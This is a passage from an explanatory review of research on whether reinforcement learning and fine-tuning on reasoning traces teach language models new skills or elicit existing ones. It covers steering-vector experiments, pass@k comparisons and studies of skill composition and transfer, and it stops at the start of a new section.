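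If training releases abilities the base model already had, a very light intervention should recover most of the gain, and the base model should catch up if it gets enough attempts. Researchers have tested these two main predictions more directly.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the first prediction by trying to reproduce the effect of training without changing the base model's weights. They used nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained to reason. Four of the trained models came from RLVR (the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters) and four from SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The method has three steps:

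1. Find the types of reasoning step. The researchers recorded the trained model's internal activations for each sentence of its traces. They then fitted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pattern of activations using a few features from a fixed list. The list had only 5 to 15 features, so each one had to cover a broad type of step, and a language model named the types from examples.
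2. Fit a steering vector for each type in the base model. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to bring about a behaviour. The base model read the trained model's traces, and the researchers looked for positions where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. They adjusted the vectors to make the base model choose the trained model's token at those positions.
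3. Let the trained model decide when to use each vector. The base model writes the answer while the trained model reads along. Wherever they disagree about the next token, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the trained model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

If this hybrid does as well as the trained model, the base model could already carry out the steps and mostly needed a signal for when to do so. The clearest comparison uses three trained versions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. These are their MATH500 scores, in percent.

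| Trained version | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RLVR) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then reinforcement learning) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across all sizes and three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 percent of the gap for the RLVR models and 11 percent for the others. The 11 percent appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely SFT-trained models average about 8.5 percent. The title of Venhoff and colleagues' paper is broader than their conclusion, which is that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while SFT on a stronger model's traces also teaches new steps.

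The particular vectors matter. In two of the RLVR pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap. Choosing the type of step at random reduced the recovery to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

The average was 76 percent, but recovery declined with model size. On the two harder benchmarks, the hybrids recovered between 83 and 107 percent of the gap for the two smallest RLVR models, but only 49 to 60 percent for the 7B and 32B models, which leaves about half of the larger models' gain unexplained. The SFT figures could be low because the researchers failed to find good vectors, a possibility they acknowledge.

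All of these tests were in mathematics. The types of step are also mostly suited to mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues say this makes it hard to test other subjects with this method. If RLVR on mathematics mostly reuses existing steps, those steps could plausibly help in other subjects, but these tests don't show that they do.

### A signal that the base model does not act on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at one of the SFT pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The researchers ran both models on the same traces. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the trace backtracked, then subtracted the average activation over all tokens in the traces. This gave a direction for each model associated with being about to backtrack.

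Adding the base model's direction to the trained model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and worked about as well as adding the trained model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model produced no backtracking. The base model's direction also did little to directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the trained model uses to determine whether to backtrack.

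Training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, so it partly released an old ability and partly taught something new. This fits the steering experiment, where the hybrid for the same pair recovered almost none of the gap. But Ward and colleagues studied only one pair, and the direction they found is at most part of the mechanism. It was active throughout the traces, often with no backtracking nearby, and even random noise made the trained model write "wait" somewhat more often.

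### How little training is enough?

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors directly with RLVR. They froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector after each layer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, this adds about 100,000 trainable numbers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The first two columns show the untrained model. In the first, it sampled its answers with some randomness, as both trained versions did, so that column is their baseline. In the second, it always chose the most likely next token.

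| Model | Untrained, sampled | Untrained, most likely token | Trained vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors did almost as well as full training. But always choosing the most likely token, without any training, gave over a third of the full gain for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. So a good part of the gain from training, especially in Llama, came from making the model's choices less random.

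Another part of the gain came from the first word of the answer. For Qwen, adding a single vector after the last layer closed about half the gap, mainly by making answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 or 11 points. For Llama, the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and others used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one well-chosen mathematics problem. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, about as much as it did with training on 1,200 problems. One problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so most of this gain must come from abilities it already had.

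*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and others, tested rewards that carried no information about which answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on MATH500 with random rewards and about 29 with correct ones. Random rewards can't teach a model to solve problems, but the training algorithm can still reinforce habits that are already common. Qwen already tended to reason by writing Python code without running it, and it did this more often after training. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen also favoured the symbols that begin Python comments.

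Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen's gains therefore reflect its pretraining as much as reinforcement learning, and results found only in Qwen models may not hold for others. Qwen's low starting scores are another reason for caution, because a 20-point gain can include better formatting as well as better reasoning.

### Do the same interventions help in other domains?

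Two studies tested interventions of this kind outside mathematics. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, started from instruction-following models. They gave a model long and short solutions to the same mathematics questions and averaged the difference in its activations. Adding this difference to the activations pushes the model towards long reasoning. They also added a second vector for the subject of the question, built from short worked solutions to similar physics, chemistry or biology questions. These are the scores on GPQA-Diamond, in percent.

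| Added to the model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 | 20.2 |
| Long-reasoning vector from mathematics | 32.3 | 26.8 |
| Subject vector | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| Both | 36.4 | 30.3 |

Only the second row tests transfer from mathematics alone, because the gains with both vectors also depended on science examples. In that row, Qwen answered 3 more of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, and Llama 13 more. Llama had started below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and some of its gain could come from giving answers in a form the grading program could read. The larger gains with both vectors fit the view that a general habit of long reasoning helps most when the model can combine it with knowledge of the subject.

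Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, searched Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for individual components that matter for reasoning. They scored each component by its estimated contribution to entire reasoning traces that end in a correct answer. They then amplified the highest-scoring components while the model answered new questions.

Amplifying components found using MATH500 raised the model's HumanEval score from 11.6 to 21.3 percent, while amplifying the most active components raised it only to 12.8. Parts of the model that matter for mathematics therefore also helped it write programs. In a separate test, switching off the highest-scoring features cut the MATH500 score from 63.0 to 28.8 percent but lowered the score on a test of general instructions only from 12.1 to 10.8. These features seem to matter much more for reasoning than for ordinary replies.

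For commonsense questions, the researchers used components identified using HumanEval rather than mathematics problems. The score rose from 21.1 to 22.7 percent on a five-option test, where guessing would give 20 percent. This is very weak evidence that the components help with common sense. The coding result is stronger, but it comes from a small model specialised in mathematics that could barely program to begin with.

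Amplifying the same components also raised the MATH500 score of a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces from 60.6 to 63.8 percent. The older components evidently remained useful after SFT. This is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion, because training can add new steps without removing the old ones.

### Can the base model catch up with more attempts?

Yue and colleagues tested the second prediction on mathematics, code and mathematics with images, giving models before and after RLVR up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models with RLVR did better with one attempt, but those without it caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

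In one RLVR training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more common but loses some rare ones. In contrast, a model trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. They took this as a sign that a teacher can add new reasoning patterns. The steering experiment later showed a similar difference between the two training methods.

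They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the RLVR model's responses. These were among the base model's most likely responses, but the test covered only two problems. It also averaged over all the tokens in a response, so changes to a few important choices would barely affect the result. The whole-trace average that Maniparambil and colleagues rejected for their novelty bonus has the same limitation.

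The main objection is that base models may reach right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a 32B model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

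Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand, choosing problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME24. Luck also can't easily explain the same pattern in code. But the hand checks covered few problems, and Wen and colleagues cite a model that kept its lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems. How much luck matters probably depends on the benchmark.

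Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer should favour sound reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while unsound reasoning gives it 10 percent of the time. Overall, 26 percent of attempts earn the reward, and the standard deviation is about 0.44. Under GRPO, the average advantages are:

- sound reasoning: (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ +1.46
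- unsound reasoning: (0.10 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.36

Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common on average, but *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that others can check the reasoning or that the reasoning determines the answer. The argument is also compatible with elicitation, because this process can make sound attempts more common only if the model sometimes produces them.

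### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

The difficulty of the training problems may explain some of the disagreement. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) created all the training data themselves, which removed the usual uncertainty about pretraining. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems needing 2 to 10 operations, then applied RLVR to problems of different lengths. A solution counted only if every step was correct, so lucky answers couldn't affect the result.

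On problems of the length used in pretraining, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. When RLVR instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The researchers suggest that common mathematics and code benchmarks resemble the first case because pretraining already covers them well. The longer problems combine familiar operations, so these gains could also support the composition explanation, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for RLVR generally.

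*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RLVR can't learn from problems the model never solves, which are the ones that would extend its abilities. As the title indicates, the paper presents a curriculum as a way around this. Maniparambil and colleagues found a gain in pass@32 after puzzle training, which also goes against the idea that training can't extend what a model solves, though their training began with SFT on a teacher's traces.

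### Which words make the difference?

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues wrote that researchers still debate whether RLVR teaches new abilities. They looked for the choices that account for RLVR's benefit. Their main experiment used 120 AIME problems to test Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained on mathematics with GRPO.

In the main intervention, both models predict the next token at each position in the text generated so far. The base model samples a token as usual unless the two models disagree on which token is most likely, in which case the trained model's choice is used. They disagree at about 4 percent of positions. The scores are in percent.

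| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices where they disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

When the base model took 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered about 90 percent of the gain in pass@1. Starting its responses with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, but inserting the word by rule made the base model much worse, so pausing to reconsider seems to help only in the right places.

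In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed words were ordinary changes in wording rather than obvious signs of reflection. Some may have had no effect on the solution. But the base model continues from the words already in the text, so one early change can redirect the rest of the response.

The researchers also tried a sampling method that favours responses with a high overall probability under the base model. If RLVR only made likely solutions more likely, this method should have had a similar effect. It added 2 to 4 points on MATH500 but didn't consistently improve results on AIME. It also produced more repetitive and unfinished responses, so the test doesn't rule out larger gains from a better way of favouring likely responses.

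With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4, which again fits Yue and colleagues' finding. The combination solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The trained model's choices can therefore be more useful than its pass@256 suggests. Its attempts are less varied than the combination's, which might explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers do not claim that RLVR created solutions the base model could never have written.

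### What would separate elicitation from learning?

No finite number of failed attempts can show that a base model is incapable of solving a problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 2.5 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to one in ten will look as if it created a new ability. In principle, a base model assigns some probability to almost any text, so it is more useful to ask whether it could produce the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

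Controlling the pretraining data gives a clearer answer. In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models on long arithmetic problems set in one context and varied the amount of data from another context, where the problems had only two operations. They then trained the models with RLVR on problems of all lengths in both contexts. When the second context made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RLVR failed to teach the models to reason in it. With 1 percent, the models improved even on problems with 20 operations.

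This suggests that RLVR needs some existing ability to build on, but that a small amount can be enough. Half of the RLVR problems came from the second context, so this isn't a test of transfer in the usual sense. Researchers could test transfer by leaving that context out of RLVR while still varying its share of pretraining. If the elicitation explanation is right, the model should improve in that context only when pretraining included enough of it.

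The small size of an intervention also doesn't show whether the base model already had the ability. A hundred thousand numbers are few compared with 7 billion, but they can still store a good deal of information, and each vector affects the calculations in every later layer. A small change might start a procedure that already works, or supply the one connection missing from a procedure that never worked. Ward and colleagues' results suggest that something like the second happened with backtracking.

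A more useful test is how much information the intervention adds about solving the problems. Adding "To" to a prompt provides almost none, so the resulting 10-point gain is good evidence that the base model already had the ability. Borrowing 4 percent of the tokens in a 6,200-token response provides about 250 choices from a model that has learned to make them. The success of this method shows that the base model can use those choices well, but not that it could have found them without training.

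## Does training teach models to combine skills they already have?

A model can know two operations and still fail to apply one to the result of the other. According to the composition explanation, training on long traces teaches models to chain operations by carrying one out, writing down the result, and using it in the next. A model that learned this from mathematics could do the same in chemistry or programming, provided it already knew the individual operations, or atomic skills, of those subjects. The elicitation explanation instead holds that the base model could already chain operations.

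### Learning f and g, then f(g(x))

Suppose f deletes any letter that repeats the one before it, and g adds a reversed copy to the end of a string. To find f(g("tee")), we first apply g, which gives "teeeet", and then f, which shortens that to "tet". In the other order, f gives "te" and g turns it into "teet". Someone who knows both functions can still get f(g("tee")) wrong by overlooking one of them, reversing the order, or applying the outer function to the original string.

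Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions like these to test whether RLVR can teach composition. They wrote 25 string functions and gave them names, such as func_16, that don't reveal what the functions do. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages.

The first stage taught the model individual functions. The researchers gave the model a function's code and an input, and it worked out the output. They kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the questions, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 examples that remained. To answer without the code, the model had to memorize what each function, such as func_16, does.

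In the second stage, the questions contained only function names, and the researchers compared several kinds of training. They split the functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, so the test problems combined functions that the model knew from the first stage but had not practised in the second.

RLVR on single functions raised accuracy to about 90 percent on problems with one function, but accuracy stayed below 25 percent on problems with two and near zero on problems with three or more. RLVR that included pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on problems with three functions and from 1 to about 15 percent on problems with four, although no training problem had more than two.

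The SFT comparison used rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct answers. After several rounds on pairs, accuracy on three functions rose by less than one point. Both methods used text the model wrote itself, so a teacher's style can't explain the difference.

Yuan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to problems with three functions. Without RLVR on pairs, more than half of the failures ignored the composition, and more than a third misunderstood its structure. After RLVR on pairs, no response ignored the composition. The model solved 28 percent of the problems, and in another 55 percent it handled the structure correctly but made a mistake in one of the functions.

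The first stage may have caused some of the earlier failures. All of its examples contained a single function, so the model could have learned to expect only one, and RLVR on pairs could have corrected that habit. But rejection fine-tuning also gave the model correct answers to pairs, and it did not correct the habit.

On hard problems with five functions, RLVR that included pairs of functions gave the model a lead over its starting checkpoint that grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly 1,000. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that base models know those benchmarks too well for the results to reveal new skills.

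### From strings to Countdown

The most relevant test for transfer used the number game Countdown. Problems with two numbers need only one operation, while those with three require the model to use the result of one operation in another. Some models learned Countdown's atomic skills in the first stage, alongside the string functions, but none were trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy over 32 attempts, in percent.

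| Skills from the first stage | RLVR on strings | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Failed | Failed |
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17 | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20 | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35 | About 6 |

Training the model to combine string functions doubled its accuracy at combining numbers. The third row is a good control because that model had reinforcement learning on the same kind of task and gained only about 3 points. But problems with two functions also take more writing than problems with one, so the model may have learned to write longer answers as well as to combine operations. Before RLVR, the model could already solve 17 percent of the three-number problems, so the training improved a weak existing ability.

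The complete failure in the first row is harder to interpret because some of the errors could be in formatting. Llama could surely add and multiply, but this version had been trained only on string problems, which require a different answer format.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models improve at mathematics and code after training on many other domains because they learn to combine skills. Models pick up plenty of atomic skills in both subjects during pretraining, so practice at combining skills in any domain can help. Domains that are rarer in pretraining would gain less because models lack some of the skills they need. This could also explain why Countdown traces helped Qwen3 in science and code but did little for InternLM in mathematics.

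### Practising the parts is not enough

Other researchers have found that skills often fail to combine. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on two mathematical skills, with no training problem that needed both. The models often scored more than 69 percent on problems that needed only one of the skills, but in almost all cases, models that had mastered both failed on problems that required combining them.

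This agrees with the string experiment, in which RLVR on single functions also failed to teach composition. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewards composition.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares practice on single-step problems with practice on composed ones, using operations on lists, trees and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Only the final answer earns a reward.

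One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single steps and another on composed problems, for the same number of training updates. Training on single steps often improved single-step accuracy but did little for composed problems. Training on composed problems clearly improved accuracy on them and maintained or improved accuracy on single steps. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a small test on calling software functions. However, each composed problem contains several operations, so the copy trained on them also got more practice at the individual steps.

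The gap between the single-step model and the model trained on composed problems widened when problems mixed insertions with deletions, and it was largest on a task that requires merging separate branches of a calculation. On that task, the single-step model performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model trained on composed problems did substantially better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

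He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a composed problem:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step problems, and C measures how well those problems cover the situations that arise in composed ones. For a problem with T steps, C is at least T. With an error rate of 1 percent and 20 steps, the lowest possible bound is therefore 20 percent. If some situation arises five times as often in these composed problems as in single-step training, C is at least 100 and the bound is at least 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

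There is no such build-up in the other direction. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, good results on composed problems guarantee good results on their first steps. For example, a model that solves 95 percent of composed problems must get the first step right at least 95 percent of the time.

Poor coverage of longer strings in the first stage may also have limited the string experiment. That stage used inputs of only 3 to 10 letters, but functions that repeat or mirror a string can pass much longer ones to the next function. A model that applied each function correctly 90 percent of the time would get three in a row right about 73 percent of the time, but the best accuracy on three functions was about 30 percent.

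The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora study this in Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations that the model could reuse. The solutions ((30 − 25) + 3) × 4 and (5 + 3) × (6 − 2) both equal 32 and use three operations, but each operation in the first depends on the one before, while the second multiplies the results of two separate calculations. By tracking success for each tree shape during RL, they separate learning to combine steps from learning to write longer solutions. They report that the gains extend to problems with more numbers than the training problems had.

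### The parts have to be there first

The composition explanation predicts little or no gain when a model lacks one of the skills it needs. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that combine remembered facts with new facts from an accompanying text. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The text names the editor, but the model has to recall the partner and the occupation from training.

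The researchers invented the people and their biographies, so Qwen2.5-1.5B could not have learned the facts in pretraining. They used SFT to teach some copies of the model to answer questions from memory and, separately, from a supplied text. They trained other copies directly on questions that combine the two skills. The table gives percent accuracy on the combined questions after SFT. A relation is a link such as "business partner of", and a chain is a sequence of relations.

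| SFT data | Familiar chains | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and text questions, separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Direct training worked well until the questions included a relation that the model hadn't practised. (The paper's appendix lists the score on those questions as 7.8 percent instead of 18.4.) Separate training produced low scores throughout, so the two skills did not combine well by themselves.

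Cheng, Yin and colleagues then applied RLVR to 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy in all three columns. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well. Neither did models that had learned from a small share of the combined questions, although they began RLVR with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills.

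The model with both skills also kept its lead over its starting checkpoint at 512 attempts, whereas the model that had learned from combined questions lost its lead by 32. The errors changed much as they had in the string experiment. Before RLVR, the model with both skills usually went wrong early in the chain, while using the supplied text. RLVR taught it to connect the two sources. Of the errors that remained, 70 percent were failures to recall a fact, and most came late in the chain.

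Lacking a method can limit a model as much as lacking a fact. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations to apply. In others, it gets the result and has to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by undoing the operations in reverse order.

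Models whose SFT examples always worked forward solved 10.7 percent of the harder reverse problems before RLVR and 11.0 percent after. RLVR never produced the backward method in a model that had not seen it. When the SFT examples included both methods, RLVR raised accuracy on these problems from 27.1 to 94.1 percent, mainly because the model learned which method suits which problem.

He et al. saw only modest gains when a task needed skills absent from training. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Combining existing skills can therefore explain transfer to problems that rearrange familiar steps, but not to problems that need an unfamiliar step.

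### Does the model need examples of composition before RLVR?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition itself, and their result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding. They chained small problems so that each part used the answer from the part before. Here is an invented example with ordinary digits, again modulo 11:

- Part 1: Three times a number is 1. What is the number? (It is 4, because 12 leaves a remainder of 1.)
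- Part 2: Adding the answer from part 1 to another number gives 2. What is that number? (It is 9.)

All the models learned to solve single problems through SFT, and some also saw two-part examples. The models then trained with RLVR on problems with three to five parts. Only the models that had seen two-part examples improved, and they improved substantially. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RLVR can extend composition but doesn't teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment, whose first stage contained only single functions.

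The difficulty of the RLVR problems is one likely reason for the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, some of which the model could already solve. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, a group of 16 attempts has about an 81 percent chance of including a success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts, and used groups of eight attempts. If the model succeeds on one attempt in a thousand, fewer than 1 percent of groups contain a success, and GRPO gets no learning signal from the rest. They did not try RLVR on two-part problems, which might have prepared the model for longer ones.

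The SFT examples may matter too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,048 worked solutions in a fixed layout, which could have made it rigid. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own responses, which probably left it with more ways to approach an unfamiliar problem.

The results of Cheng, Yin and colleagues fit this account better than they first appear to, because their "atomic" questions already chained two to five facts. The model could therefore already follow a chain before RLVR, and only had to learn to switch between memory and text along the way. The models that learned composition in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment likewise had both single problems and two-part examples to build on. The next table compares the experiments.

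| Study | Before RLVR | Problems in RLVR | Effect on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Almost none beyond two functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs, with or without single functions | Gain, including on longer chains |
| *OMEGA* | General training | Separate mathematical skills | Mostly failure |
| He and colleagues | General training | Single steps | Little gain |
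| He and colleagues | General training | Composed problems | Clear gain |
| Cheng, Yin and colleagues | Memory and text questions, separately | Combined questions | Gain, even with unfamiliar relations |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |

In these experiments, composition improved when the model already had the component skills, RLVR rewarded combining them, and the model could probably solve some of the training problems from the start. The models in *OMEGA* and in He and colleagues' single-step runs had the component skills, but training didn't reward combining them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded composition, but probably on problems that were too hard for models trained only on single problems.

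The disagreement remains unsettled. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to write small programs from a fixed set of operations. They found that models learned to combine the operations during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from a handful of examples that couldn't be solved any other way. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts didn't teach this ability. Reinforcement learning maintained it but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

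The kind of task could explain part of this. A string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to apply them. To write a program or solve one of *OMEGA*'s problems, a model usually has to work out which operations to combine. That search is also a large part of solving hard problems in mathematics or science. Countdown requires it too, which makes the transfer from strings to Countdown more impressive. However, accuracy on Countdown fell from 35 percent with three numbers to about 6 percent with four.

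### A hundred thousand tasks from 86

No training set can include every combination of skills, but theoretical work suggests that a model doesn't have to practise each one. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, an ICML 2026 paper, attributes reinforcement learning's gains on unfamiliar tasks to the recombination of reusable steps. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many tasks a learner has to see.

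Suppose every task has T steps and each step uses one of D operations, so there are Dᵀ possible tasks. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a suitable learner can handle all of them after training on D × ln(100DT) tasks chosen at random. Here, that is 10 × ln(5,000), which rounds up to 86 tasks.

Training on 86 random tasks is enough because the learner only has to learn ten operations at each of five steps, rather than each task separately. That makes 50 items in all, and every training task contains five of them. The chance that all 86 tasks miss a particular item is 0.9⁸⁶, or about 0.01 percent, so the chance that they miss at least one of the 50 is below 1 percent. When a new task arrives, the learner uses worked examples of it to identify the operation at each step.

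The theorem assumes the learner has unlimited examples of each training task, and it does not guarantee that a transformer will learn this way. To check, the researchers trained transformers on a parity puzzle. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. For example, if the string is 10110 and the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, those positions contain three ones, so the answer is 1. The model gets several strings with their answers and has to predict the answer for a new string.

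With a chain of thought, the examples also show the running result after each secret position, here 1, 0, 1. Each step adds one more bit, so a ten-bit string allows only ten choices per step. Without the running results, the examples give only the final answer, and every secret set looks like a separate operation. The formula then gives no saving, because T is 1 and D is the total number of tasks.

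The experiments matched this prediction. With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 possible tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew if the model used a chain of thought, but otherwise stayed only slightly above chance however many tasks it trained on. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, training on about 122 tasks gave over 95 percent accuracy on the remaining 6,300 or so.

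The intermediate results give the model more steps in which to calculate, and they also show during training which operation each step uses. The extra computation explanation leaves out this second benefit. The researchers could also read the secret position for each step from the model's internal activations with 91 to 100 percent accuracy, which suggests that the model identifies the operation before carrying it out.

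Long chains needed more training than the theory predicts. In a task that translates a word through a series of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the series, not its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate along the chain, a problem that He and colleagues also describe.

The argument also depends on different tasks using the same steps. The researchers tested this by leaving some parity tasks with ten bits and three secret positions out of training. When no training task had both the fourth and sixth bits among its secret positions, the model still reached 96.2 percent accuracy on tasks that did. But when no training task had the fifth bit as its second secret position, accuracy on tasks that did was 45.6 percent, about the same as guessing. Training on the fifth bit at other steps did not help the model use it at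 the second step.

Transfer between subjects usually violates the theorem's assumption of shared steps. Mathematics and physics share some operations, such as solving an equation, but a mathematics trace contains no step that predicts the product of a chemical reaction, so the theorem can't explain why mathematics training would help a model make that prediction. The model would have to know the chemical step from pretraining and have learned from mathematics only how to pass results from one step to the next. The string experiment gives some evidence that this can happen, since practice with one group of functions helped with functions outside that group and with Countdown. In both cases, though, the researchers had already taught the model the operations missing from that practice. In real subjects, nobody has a complete list of the operations a model needs, or of those it already knows.

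## Why does the training method change how much transfers?

Two copies of a model can learn the same mathematics, one by imitating a teacher's solutions (SFT) and the other by practising on its own (RLVR), and end up with different abilities in other domains. Many researchers have concluded that gains from RLVR transfer to new domains while gains from SFT do not. More recent experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from whether the model trains on its own text or someone else's, and from how long the SFT runs lasted.

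The small disturbance explanation is the most directly relevant here. A model trained on mathematics can do better at chemistry only if it still knows chemistry and can still state an answer properly, so a training method that does less damage to this knowledge and skill may lead to more transfer.

### Memorising a rule

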